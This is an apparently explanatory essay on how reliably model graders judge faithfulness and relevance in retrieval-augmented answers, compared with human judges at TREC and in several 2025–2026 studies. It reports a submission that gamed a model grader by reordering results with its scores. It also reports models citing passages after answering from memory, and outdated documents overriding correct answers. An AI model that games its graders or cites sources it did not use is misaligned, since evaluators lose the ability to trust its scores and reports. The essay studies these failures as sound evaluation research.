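Although GPT-4o's labels often differed from the human judges' labels, the two sets produced similar rankings of the 45 systems. Kendall's tau between the rankings was above 0.79 for both weighted precision and weighted recall, whether or not the judges saw GPT-4o's labels.

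This is possible partly because much of the disagreement came from GPT-4o consistently giving higher scores than people did. With the track's weights, the labels people assigned from scratch average 0.53, and GPT-4o's average 0.64. Raising every system's score by the same amount doesn't change their order. For example, the system that people ranked first for precision scored 0.79 with them and 0.87 with GPT-4o, which also ranked it first.

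Averaging helps too. People labeled about 150 pairs per system, so a label that was too high for one sentence could cancel one that was too low for another. The systems' precision also varied widely, from about 0.8 down to about 0.1 on the human labels, and a few points of error rarely reverse gaps that large.

Weak systems can inflate tau, because any grader can tell them from strong ones. Among the 20 systems that people scored highest for precision, GPT-4o's published scores put 25 of the 190 pairs in the opposite order, which gives a tau of 0.74, somewhat lower than the tau for all systems.

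GPT-4o and the human judges apparently scored different amounts of text for one system, webis-manual, so the gap between its precision scores (0.70 with GPT-4o and below 0.15 with people) may not reflect a real disagreement. In the published tables, its answers average 14 sentences in GPT-4o's results and fewer than two in the human results.

Agreement between average automatic and human scores doesn't help someone who needs to grade a single answer. Thakur and colleagues found that the two kinds of scores differed widely for individual systems on individual topics, even though their averages agreed.

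### Who was right when they disagreed?

To find out, Thakur and colleagues sampled about 15 disagreements per topic, 537 in all, and had a new person judge them from scratch.

| Condition in the first round | New judge matched GPT-4o | Matched the first human | Matched neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| GPT-4o's label shown | 52% | 37% | 11% |

Thakur and colleagues take this as evidence that models can be a reliable alternative to human judges of support. In their view, the NIST judges misread many passages. In one example, an answer stated that Taylor Swift and her boyfriend Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The passage gave both ages, but the human judge chose "no support". The judges tended to miss statements in the middle or at the end of a passage.

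Human judges also sometimes marked a sentence as fully supported when the passage didn't support it at all, perhaps because they already knew or believed the claim. One judge did this with a sentence about Taylor Swift dating Harry Styles, though the quoted passage names only two other boyfriends. GPT-4o correctly chose "no support" for the same sentence.

GPT-4o made different mistakes:

- It treated similar terms as the same, for example "police" and "security specialists".
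- It overlooked part of a sentence, especially the end, and gave full support to the whole.
- It gave partial support when the passage was on the same theme but supported nothing in the sentence.

A grader could easily make the second mistake on the jacket answer, because the unsupported refund time comes at the end of a sentence whose first half is supported. The third mistake probably explains some of the most common type of disagreement in the table, the 15.1% of pairs that people labeled "none" and GPT-4o labeled "partial".

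The re-judging calls for more caution because it relied on one fairly generous judge, who marked half of the disputed pairs "full support". The NIST judges had marked 47% of them "no support". Generosity alone would favor GPT-4o. According to the from-scratch table, someone who marked every disputed pair "full" without reading it would match GPT-4o about 36% of the time and the first human judge about 24%.

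The actual gap, 51% to 31%, is wider than that and too large to be sampling noise in about 330 pairs, so the NIST judges probably did make many of the mistakes. But GPT-4o also failed to match the new judge on about half of the disputed pairs. And because the sample left out the pairs on which GPT-4o and the first human agreed, it can't show whether they shared mistakes or how accurate either was overall.

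Thakur and colleagues also gave the disputed pairs to another model, Llama 3.1 405B. On the from-scratch disputes, its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the human judges. Their agreement adds little support for GPT-4o's labels, because two models given the same prompt may well make the same mistakes. Both models labeled about half of the disputed pairs "partial".

### Does showing the label correct people or anchor them?

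People agreed with GPT-4o 56% of the time when they couldn't see its label and 72% when they could. Seeing the label may have led them to reread the passage and notice something they had missed. Or it may have anchored them, meaning they accepted a plausible suggestion they wouldn't have come up with themselves.

The labels seem to have changed people's minds mostly in borderline cases, where anchoring is most likely. One-step disagreements fell from 37% of pairs to 20%, but disagreements between "full" and "none" stayed at about 7.5%. When a person misses the supporting statement, they typically choose "none" while GPT-4o chooses "full". If the labels had mainly corrected such slips, this combination should have become rarer, but it went from 5.9% to 6.3%.

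The re-judging suggests the same explanation. People who overrule a label they can see should have good grounds, yet the new judge agreed with them in only 37% of the remaining disputes. Still, the two conditions covered different topics, which may have differed in difficulty, so the comparison is weak evidence for either explanation.

In a controlled experiment on a different task, people anchored strongly on a model's suggestions. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowd workers tag quotes from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some worked alone, and others saw tags suggested by a model. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they made them more confident, and people adopted so many that the overall distribution of tags changed. Using these assisted tags as reference labels significantly raised the models'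 measured performance.

Workers who saw suggestions failed simple comprehension checks no more often than those who didn't, so they weren't just inattentive. But choosing a theme for a quote is more subjective than deciding whether a passage gives a refund time. People may resist a wrong suggestion more easily when they can see that the passage lacks the information.

Recording a person's judgment both before and after they see the label would help separate the two effects. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study that labeled what texts reveal about their writers, showed people the model's labels only after their first judgment. The model caught things that people had overlooked. For example, it tagged the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the writer was vegetarian.

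### Newer graders at TREC 2025

The next year's track used GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to grade support on 17 narratives, and NIST judges graded the same systems. Upadhyay and colleagues report that the model again ranked the systems much as the judges did but gave them higher scores. For example, no-llm-refined had a precision of 0.84 under the judges' grades and 0.95 under the model's.

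The increase varied a lot between systems. nugget-generation gained only 0.04, from 0.78 to 0.82, while lg_nt_q4d12l3_c rose from 0.49 to 0.80 and moved from 17th place to sixth on weighted recall. A developer who assumed that the model raised every system's score equally would have badly misjudged lg_nt_q4d12l3_c.

The track also scored how many vital nuggets each answer contained, replacing people with models one step at a time. The table gives strict vital recall for the two systems people ranked highest.

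| Who graded relevance | Who finalized the nuggets | Who looked for them in answers | Kun-Third | LAS-agentic-RAG-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People, editing a model's list | People | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| People | People, editing a model's list | GPT-4.1 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| People | Models | GPT-4.1 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Models | Models | GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

The biggest jump for both systems came in the second row. The answers and nuggets were the same as in the first row, but GPT-4.1 judged more of the nuggets fully present than people did. Its grading raised the scores of all 20 systems in the manual results by 0.03 to 0.16 and put LAS-agentic-RAG-agent ahead of Kun-Third.

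For these two systems, the fully automatic scores in the last row look closest to the human ones, but this seems to be because two differences partly cancel. GPT-4.1 finds nuggets too readily, which raises the scores, while the automatic relevance labels lead to a different list of nuggets, on which these systems score lower. Upadhyay and colleagues found that rankings by strict vital recall matched the human ranking least well in the fully automatic setting and best in the second row, where only the search for nuggets was automatic. A score close to the human one therefore isn't evidence that the grader is making the same judgments.

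People and models agreed least about relevance, where the best automatic graders had agreement fractions of only 0.30 to 0.34. These fractions probably don't measure simply how often the grades were identical, because Upadhyay and colleagues counted ties separately and also calculated fractions for submissions that didn't use the 0-to-4 scale.

Kappa is easier to interpret than the agreement fraction because it corrects for chance. One submission had an agreement fraction of 0.32 but a kappa of 0.00, so a fraction in this range can mean no more than chance agreement. The highest kappa was 0.21, for a version of GPT-OSS 120B. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.15 and GPT-5 reached 0.10. Yet when Upadhyay and colleagues combined the grades of several models to rank search systems, the ranking was again close to the human one.

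### Two experts and 50 answers

In a small study, *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, October 2026) found much better agreement. Two experts in RAG evaluation independently scored 50 answers for faithfulness from 0 to 1, without seeing the scores from Ragas, which ran on GPT-5.1.

| Measure | Expert 1 and expert 2 | Expert 1 and Ragas |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation (Pearson's *r*; 1 is perfect) | 0.96 | 0.83 |
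| Kappa, splitting scores at 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Scores within 0.1 of each other | 80% | 54% |
| Scores within 0.2 of each other | 96% | 86% |

The second expert's scores had a correlation of 0.77 with those from Ragas.

A kappa of 0.92 is much higher than TREC's 0.33, partly because the scores were split at 0.5. The split only tests whether an answer is mostly faithful, so an expert's 0.6 counts as agreement with a Ragas score of 1. But even when TREC's labels are reduced to two, the kappa between people and GPT-4o stays well below 0.92. It is 0.37 when "partial" is merged with "full" and 0.47 when "partial" is merged with "none".

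The task was also easier. The 50 questions came from datasets such as SQuAD and HotpotQA, where most questions have one short factual answer, and the experts could check the answer against all of the retrieved context. TREC used open-ended queries, such as how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships, and its judges had to decide whether one passage supported every part of a long sentence. GPT-5.1 is also a much newer grader than GPT-4o. Two specialists scoring 50 answers can probably stay more alert than a team scoring thousands of pairs.

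The kappa of 0.92 also depends partly on chance, because the sample has only 50 answers. The expert and Ragas scored only one or two of them on opposite sides of 0.5, so a few more mismatches would have lowered the kappa considerably.

GPT-5.1's scores agreed more closely with the experts' than with other models'. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 220 examples with the same instructions, and its scores had a correlation of 0.44 and a kappa of 0.35 with GPT-5.1's. This casts doubt on whether the figures from the 50 answers would hold in a larger sample.

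Levy and colleagues are careful not to conclude too much from the experts' scores. They tested 122 RAG configurations for faithfulness, so 50 answers are fewer than one for every two configurations, far too few to check a ranking. In a separate test, two model judges compared answers from 12 configurations, mostly in pairs that Ragas had scored almost equally. They called 79% of the comparisons ties, and the ranking from the rest had a correlation of −0.36 with the Ragas ranking. Rankings of near-equal systems can evidently depend on how the judge is asked to assess them.

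### Reading literally and reading between the lines

Sometimes the judges disagree and neither is wrong. Suppose the jacket chatbot adds, "You can't get the refund in cash," and Passage 1 reads, "Refunds go to the original card." Most shoppers would accept that the claim follows from the passage, but a literal judge could object that the passage never mentions cash.

In one of TREC's examples, an answer said that "some partners" had taken advantage of Swift's naivety, while the passage described her feeling this about one partner. The human judge labeled this full support, and GPT-4o labeled it partial support. Thakur and colleagues count GPT-4o's label as the mistake. But the instructions required the passage to support all the information in the sentence, and on a strict reading, a passage about one partner doesn't fully support a claim about "some partners".

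*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) examines a task that requires inference. Five models wrote one-sentence interpretations of what people meant in interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the interpretations for faithfulness and other qualities, and human judges rated a sample of 60 for accuracy, nuance and coherence.

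In one interview, the interviewer said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot," which a model interpreted as astonishment. People rated the interpretation 4.89 out of 5, but Claude gave it the equivalent of 2 for faithfulness because it introduced information that was "not explicitly stated". Another excerpt read, "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay," which was interpreted as the speaker describing extensive experience as an educator. Claude gave that interpretation full marks, while people gave it 2.22.

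The second case is more worrying, because nothing in the excerpt mentions extensive experience. Han and colleagues conclude that the faithfulness score penalized reasonable inferences and rewarded text that merely stayed on topic. But the comparison isn't quite fair to Claude, because people were rating the quality of the interpretation while Claude was checking whether it stayed within the text. An interpretation that goes beyond the literal words should get a high quality rating, but it may also deserve a low faithfulness score.

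Automatic graders sometimes read less literally than people. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* compared human and GPT-4o relevance grades from TREC 2024 and found that each side sometimes drew inferences the other wouldn't accept, but GPT-4o more often made connections that people considered unwarranted. The wording of the question may contribute to this. Asking whether a passage helps may lead a grader to find connections, while asking whether a sentence adds anything may lead it to find additions. In both cases, a benchmark that doesn't specify how much inference to allow will count a difference in how literally graders and people read as an error.

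### The dispute over replacing human relevance judges

The same study started a dispute by concluding that automatic relevance grades could replace human ones for ranking search systems. GPT-4o, using the UMBRELA prompt, graded passages from 77 submissions. Its ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.89 with the human ranking on the study's main measure, nDCG, which rewards a system for putting the most relevant passages near the top. Adding human judges didn't bring the ranking noticeably closer to the fully manual one, whether they saw only the passages that GPT-4o hadn't rejected or saw those passages along with its grades. Both methods saved about 40% of the reading.

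*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) had already reported a tau almost as high, 0.86, with an older model. But it argued against dropping human judges, mainly because search systems exist to serve people and "LLMs are not people".

Ian Soboroff, who works on TREC at NIST, argues in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) that grading a passage for relevance and retrieving it are the same problem, since both require predicting whether the passage is relevant. If a model makes the relevance judgments, no system can score better than that model. For example, if a new retriever finds the page that gives loyal customers 60 days, but the grader wrongly marks the page irrelevant, the retriever loses points for a correct result.

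Soboroff acknowledges that human labels also set a ceiling on measurable performance, but matching human judgment has always been the goal of search. He recalls that in a 2001 experiment, he and two colleagues marked documents as relevant at random. The best systems looked like the worst, because both retrieve documents that few other systems find. Labels can therefore penalize the systems that improve on the rest.

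Clarke and Dietz (2024) reanalyzed the TREC data in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* and found that tau fell from 0.89 for all systems to 0.51 for the top 20. This matters because researchers usually want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones.

One submission, from Clarke's team, showed how to exploit the grader. The team gathered the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and ordered its results by those grades. This run finished fifth on the automatic grades and 28th on the human ones.

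Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every system did something similar in good faith. They reordered each system's results by UMBRELA's grades and scored them both ways:

| | Original results | Reordered by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Tau with the human ranking, top 60 systems | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Tau, top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Tau, top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

Twelve of the reordered systems scored above 0.95 on the automatic grades, close to perfect, but only 0.68 to 0.72 on the human ones. Reordering still consistently raised the systems' human scores, so UMBRELA is useful for ranking passages. This usefulness is central to the objection, because developers have every reason to build a good grader into their systems, and once they do, it can no longer measure those systems independently.

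The figures for the top systems are less decisive than they look, because they rest on 27 queries and Clarke and Dietz concede that some of the differences may be noise. They also don't compare the figures with those from a second set of human judges, who might have reordered the top 20 too. Soboroff cites a 1998 study in which people disagreed about relevance without changing the order of the systems, but Clarke and Dietz's point is specifically about the top systems.

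Agreement between model and human judges also depends on the score used. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that in earlier work on Portuguese collections, model labels reproduced the human ranking on nDCG but not on simpler measures, such as the share of relevant documents among the first ten.

More recent results weaken one of the objections. In the 2025 track's published nDCG scores, tau between the human and automatic rankings is about 0.81 for the 20 search systems that people ranked highest, and the top two are the same in both. Using several models instead of one to produce the automatic grades may have helped, though some of the 20 systems were close variants from the same team. But results from ordinary submissions can't answer the circularity objection, because it concerns what happens after developers build the grader into their systems.

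## What can a high score fail to show?

A faithfulness grader could agree with human judges on every answer and still pass one that gives a buyer the wrong return window, because the score doesn't test whether the retrieved passages are correct. It also doesn't show whether the answer helped anyone or where the model got it.

### Outdated and false sources

If a shop has cut its return window from 30 days to 14 but the retriever still fetches the old page, the faithful answer is "30 days", which is wrong. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how often an outdated document makes a model abandon a correct answer. They collected 317 cases from medicine, law, software and platform policy in which an official source had reversed its position. In one, the US Supreme Court overruled a forty-year-old doctrine that required courts to defer to federal agencies.

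Each model first answered without any document. Ahmed and colleagues then took the questions it had answered correctly, added a genuine but outdated document, and calculated

$$P = \frac{\text{correct answers that became wrong with the outdated document}}{\text{correct answers without any document}}$$

Without an instruction to trust the document, *P* was 30% for Llama and 37% for Qwen. Telling the models to follow the document raised it to 66% and 75%. In a separate stress test, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. On these questions, a faithfulness grader would pass an answer that repeats the old advice and fail one that sticks to the current advice.

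For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the document the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. The models' answers changed little. When the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. That task is much easier because the model only has to compare two dates. Whoever maintains the documents has the harder job of recording when each one expires.

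*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) proposes a similar measurement, the Parametric Override Rate, and also tracks accuracy as the share of misleading passages rises. Both measurements work only for questions the model can already answer correctly without retrieval. If the shop's return policy was not in the model's training data, there is no correct answer for a misleading passage to override, so the shop would have to check its pages for expired rules instead.

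How often this happens in ordinary use is unclear. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark built around outdated information, found that retrievers returned outdated documents for more than half of its questions, and that these documents harmed answers far more than distracting documents did. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026), a standard RAG system answered only 15% of 500 questions correctly when its only passage stated a popular misconception. That test was a deliberate worst case, and the system may have refused to answer some of the other 85%.

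### When the passages disagree

When retrieved pages disagree, a faithfulness score doesn't show whether an answer is current. For example, a search for how many countries have recognized same-sex marriage may return pages that give 35, 37 and 38. A grader that looks for support would pass an answer with any of these numbers, because one of the pages supports it. A grader that looks for contradictions, applied strictly, would fail all three answers, because each conflicts with the other pages.

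In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (2025), Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues ran 458 queries through Google Search, had experts label how the results for each query related to one another, and defined what a good answer should do in each case.

| How the sources relate | Queries | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| They agree | 161 | Answers directly, without inventing a debate |
| They give different but compatible answers | 115 | Combines them |
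| Opinions or research findings conflict | 115 | Sets out the positions neutrally |
| Some are out of date | 62 | Gives the newest information |
| Some are false | 5 | Ignores the false ones |

The models' answers were generally accurate and grounded in the sources, but they often didn't handle disagreements between sources in the right way. Asking the models to reason about the type of conflict first helped substantially. Measuring how well an answer handles a conflict takes a separate grade, which requires someone to label the conflict beforehand.

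Cattan and colleagues describe 65% of the queries as conflicting, but this includes queries whose answers are compatible. The sources were incompatible for 182 queries, or 40%, and the benchmark drew its queries from datasets chosen because they tend to produce conflicts. It has only five cases of false information, too few to show how well models handle it.

### Refusals and copied sentences

Suppose the chatbot has both jacket passages and replies, "I don't know." The reply makes no false claim, but the buyer has learned nothing. The scores described so far treat it very differently.

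| Score | Likely treatment of "I don't know" |
|---|---|
| Ragas faithfulness | Unsupported |
| RAGBench adherence | Supported, as an admission that information is missing |
| DeepEval faithfulness | Full marks, because it contradicts nothing |
| NomaDamas' response relevancy | 0, because it is noncommittal |
| FACTS Grounding | Fails, because it doesn't address the request |
| Vectara's hallucination rate | Left out, with the share of articles summarized reported separately |
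| TREC's strict vital recall | 0, because it contains no nuggets |

Mohammadi doesn't consider the Ragas result a flaw, only a reason not to use such scores when the context is deliberately incomplete.

To judge a refusal, a benchmark has to know whether the passages contained the answer. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* tested both situations in 2023. Each model received either the right passage or a loosely related one that was unlikely to help, along with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the answer wasn't there. These are the refusal rates on real Google queries:

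| Model | With an irrelevant passage | With the right passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 98.4% | 47.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 97.8% | 57.8% |
| Flan-T5 | 92.0% | 24.8% |
| Alpaca | 0% | 0% |

A test that used only irrelevant passages would have ranked GPT-3.5 first, even though it also refused almost half of the questions when it was given a passage containing the answer. The models are long obsolete, but testing with both relevant and irrelevant passages is still a good method.

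*Trust or Abstain?* (2026) scores a system by subtracting its wrong answers from its correct ones and dividing by the number of questions, so refusing every question earns 0. On 100 questions, a system that answers all of them and gets 70 right scores 0.40. A system that gets 50 right and 5 wrong and refuses the other 45 scores 0.45, even though it answers fewer questions correctly. The score therefore needs to appear with *coverage*, the share of questions the system answers, which is 100% for the first system and 55% for the second.

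A copied answer can also get a perfect faithfulness score and be useless, as when the chatbot tells the buyer "Shops open at nine". Copying works especially well on K-Precision, the 2023 study's own faithfulness score, because it measures the share of the answer's words that appear in the passage. K-Precision can also miss a reversed meaning. "The buyer pays return postage if the item is faulty" scores 0.9 against passage 2 because nine of its ten words are there. On ordinary answers, K-Precision tracked human judgments almost as well as a GPT-4 grader did (correlations of 0.50 and 0.55), so a good correlation on such answers doesn't show that a score can detect a system that copies.

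Completeness and nugget scores would expose useless copying, just as nugget recall exposed the thin answers of TREC's no-llm-refined.

### Citations added after the fact

A model that already knows Berlin is the capital of Germany can say so from memory, then look for a passage that agrees and cite it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this *post-rationalization*. They define a citation as faithful only if the passage supports the statement and also helped to cause it. A support grader checks only the first condition, and the sentence and citation look the same whether or not the second is met.

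Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization in Command R+, a model trained to write cited answers. They gave it real Google queries with five Wikipedia passages each. They then took a short phrase for which the model had cited a passage, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different passage and asked again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if that passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if it had already been cited for something else.

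Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5 7B and added a control that measured how often the model cites the passage when nothing has been added to it. For passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in the answer, the control rate was 100% because of how the test selects them, so the 55% is hard to interpret. For relevant but uncited passages, the control rate was 0, so any citation could be attributed to the added words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

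This happened for 14% to 15% of cited sentences on two Wikipedia datasets, 9% on a third, and 3% on a dataset of web passages. Three search agents trained from the same model and rewarded for correct answers did no better, and one did slightly worse on the web passages. The test would probably have detected an improvement of seven points or more, but it could have missed a smaller one.

The moved citations show that the markers follow wording. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by examining the internals of Llama 3.1 8B and finding that its citation decisions relied heavily on shallow cues such as matching names. But a model could take the answer from the Ledger article and then attach the wrong marker. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that, once the words are in the cartoon passage, citing it could count as obeying the instruction to use the passages.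 They didn't check any cases by hand to see which interpretation fits.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether answers come from memory. They took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, changed it everywhere in the passages, and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false value, and had relied on memory if it gave the original.

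The share of classifiable claims that came from the model's memory ranged from 1.2% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 15.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. It was 13.3% in the Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims taken from the passages.

The exact rates depend on how far the edit moves the date. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. A model may read a passage and reject an absurd date, which the test would count as memory, so the small edits probably give the better estimate.

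Abbas and colleagues conclude that checking whether a passage supports a claim can't detect when a model made the claim from memory. This must be right for ordinary passages, because if the passage gives 1990 and the model also learned 1990 in training, the passage does support the claim. But their experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems. An entailment model did no better than chance at identifying the claims made from memory, even though it was given edited passages that no longer contained the claimed value. A better grader should have flagged those claims as unsupported, so the result mostly shows that the entailment model failed to detect changed numbers.

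A supporting passage may be enough for a reader who only wants to confirm a fact, even if the model got the fact elsewhere. But where the model got it matters when the source changes. A chatbot that remembers the 30-day window may keep giving it after the shop updates its page to 14 days. Editing the passage and asking again would reveal this in advance. *ProvenAI* (2026) instead removes a source and checks whether the answer or its citations change. Removal is easier to apply to any kind of claim, but it can miss a source's influence because the model may get the same fact from another passage or from memory. Editing is limited too, since only about a sixth of the answers in one set of long explanations contained a number that Abbas and colleagues could change.

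### Failures across a conversation

Suppose the buyer mentions that the jacket was on sale, and two messages later asks how long they have to return it. The answer "You have 30 days from delivery" is faithful to passage 1 and addresses the latest question. But passage 1 also bars returns of sale items, so the buyer can't return the jacket. A grader given only the latest question can't detect this error.

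Chhabra and colleagues designed their Dell grader for this problem. It receives the conversation so far and a description of the case, along with the passages and the reply. One of its eight scores, *resolution alignment*, measures whether the reply follows the required order of steps and accounts for what the customer has already tried. In their example, a support article requires software version 2.14 before a firmware update. A reply that tells the customer to install the firmware immediately uses the right article but omits the software requirement that makes the update safe.

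They compared two models on real support cases. The table gives the scores for the longer queries.

| Score | Llama 3.3 70B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Generic faithfulness | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Generic answer relevance | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Case-aware grounding | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Resolution alignment | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Weighted total of the eight case-aware scores | 0.71 | 0.81 |

Llama scored higher on generic faithfulness but gpt-oss had the higher case-aware total, so a company's choice between them would depend on which score it used. gpt-oss also had the higher total when Llama itself was the grader (0.71 to 0.66). On shorter queries, the original grader's scores showed no clear difference between the two models.

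Part of the reversal comes from how the two graders define support, since their scores differ even on grounding. The case-aware grader also counts the case description as support, which may help gpt-oss. More importantly, Chhabra and colleagues don't report which model's customers got their problems fixed. The grader scores one reply at a time, and averaging those scores over a conversation can hide a single dangerous instruction. No score measures the outcome of the whole case, including whether the problem was solved and whether any step did harm.

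### Does training for faithfulness lower accuracy?

In the 2023 study, Flan-T5 had the highest K-Precision, but GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 gave correct answers more often. This suggested that greater faithfulness might reduce correctness. However, the models were trained differently, and K-Precision penalizes the longer answers that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to write. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) also reports that existing methods for keeping a model to its context increase the risk that it misreads the context.

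Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, tested the question by training models with and without a reward for faithfulness. They used 20,000 questions that require facts from several documents. For each one, the model received a mixture of useful and distracting documents and wrote a plan, a list of the documents it would use, its reasoning and an answer. It earned rewards for four things:

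- following the format
- listing the right documents
- giving the correct answer
- reasoning faithfully, according to a grader, Qwen3-30B, that checked whether the parts fitted together and the documents supported the claims

The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B, in percent. Exact match is the share of answers that match a reference answer, ignoring details such as capitals and punctuation.

| Test set | Measure | Before training | Trained without the faithfulness reward | Trained with all four rewards |
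|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | Exact match | 35.8 | 51.5 | 53.1 |
| MuSiQue | Faithfulness | 58.5 | 82.0 | 83.9 |
| HotpotQA | Exact match | 56.5 | 62.5 | 64.1 |
| HotpotQA | Faithfulness | 83.3 | 94.8 | 96.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Exact match | 57.9 | 76.5 | 78.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Faithfulness | 76.9 | 94.7 | 96.8 |

The last two columns show the effect of the faithfulness reward alone, which added 1.6 to 1.8 points of exact match. Across all 12 combinations of test set and output format, it raised accuracy by an average of 1.75 points and faithfulness by 1.89, and never lowered either. Most of the improvement in accuracy and faithfulness came from the other rewards.

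The models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters also improved on both measures after the full training. The 0.5-billion-parameter model got fewer than 2% of answers right on every test set.

The training always rewarded correct answers as well as faithfulness, so the experiment can't show what would happen if a developer rewarded faithfulness alone. The same grader supplied both the training reward and the final faithfulness scores. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Insider Knowledge* that when developers build a system around the grader that scores it, scores can rise without matching gains in human judgment. They recommend blind evaluation and a variety of methods. Liu and colleagues had two people check the grader on 500 of the trained model's MuSiQue responses, and it agreed with them 93% of the time, which reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

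The choice of questions probably matters most. The useful documents led to the right answer, so following them made a model both more faithful and more accurate. With the outdated documents in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, telling models to follow the source roughly doubled the number of correct answers they abandoned. Whether faithfulness reduces accuracy therefore depends on how good the sources are.

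*Trust or Abstain?* reports accuracy separately for questions where only the context has the right answer and questions where only the model's memory does. If training raises accuracy on the first group and lowers it on the second, the model has learned to follow its documents whether or not they are right.

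## How can a grader be tested and corrected before it is relied on?

A grader's accuracy varies with the documents and the labeling rules, so a developer has to test it on answers from the system it will grade. Suppose the shop has logged 10,000 of its chatbot's answers, and the grader flags 2,000 (20%) as unfaithful. The shop wants to know how many answers really are unfaithful and whether it can act on any particular flag.

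### Rules first, then a sample

The shop should start by writing down what each label means. Half of the second sentence in the jacket answer is right, so the rules must cover partial support. They must also cover filler such as "Happy shopping!" and replies such as "I don't know".

*Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes a careful version of this step. Its human judges compared RAG answers with known right answers and gave 1 for a full answer, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for a failure or a factual conflict. They had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot of 350 tasks before labeling the rest. Three people then labeled each of 1,994 answers, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.79. Agreement may be lower in a faithfulness test, because searching several passages for support is harder than comparing two answers.

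Graders need a separate rule for refusals because chatbots often hedge. For *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), one person checked a grader's labels on 100 replies to unanswerable questions. They disagreed on 16, and in 10 of those the grader labeled the reply a refusal and the person didn't. The paper calls this a bias that favors no particular model. But if disagreements were equally likely in either direction, a split at least that uneven would occur about 45% of the time. All 100 replies also came from GPT-4o-mini, so the check couldn't show whether the grader favors some models over others.

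The next step is to draw a sample with enough errors to measure how many the grader catches. If 14% of the shop's answers are unfaithful, 200 random ones will include about 28. At the 1% rate in RAGBench's legal data, 200 would include about two, which is far too few. To find more errors, the shop could label a larger share of the flagged answers than of the unflagged ones, but it would have to reweight the results. Suppose it labels 100 flagged and 100 unflagged answers, and finds that 57 of the flagged ones and 4 of the others are unfaithful. If each flagged answer in the sample represents 20 in the log and each unflagged one represents 80, the log contains about 1,140 caught errors and 320 missed ones. The grader's catch rate is then about 78%, compared with 93% (57 of 61) without reweighting.

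The developer should not have used any of these test answers to tune the grader's prompt. Arawjo (2026) notes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that tools for building graders rarely separate tuning data from test data.

### Comparing the grader with each person

At least two people should label every answer without seeing the grader's labels, since TREC's judges agreed with GPT-4o much more often when they could see its labels. The shop can then compare the grader with each person, and the people with each other.

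*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) shows why it is useful to compare a grader with each human labeler separately. Two people labeled the same 49 claims and agreed on 87.8%, then each labeled a different set of about 100. GPT-5.2 agreed with one person on 94.1% of claims and with the other on only 82.4%, a difference that a single average would have hidden. It had flagged 12 claims that the second person accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly. But the second person's set may also have been harder. Having both people label both sets would have settled the question.

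The results should also list misses and false alarms separately. Against the stricter comparison, another grader, Grok 4.1 Fast, missed 14 unsupported claims and raised 6 false alarms, so it was lenient as well as inaccurate. Breaking the errors down by type is even more useful, because a grader that mostly misses unsupported details at the end of a sentence needs a different fix from one that flags greetings as unsupported.

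### How a pooled label can flatter a grader

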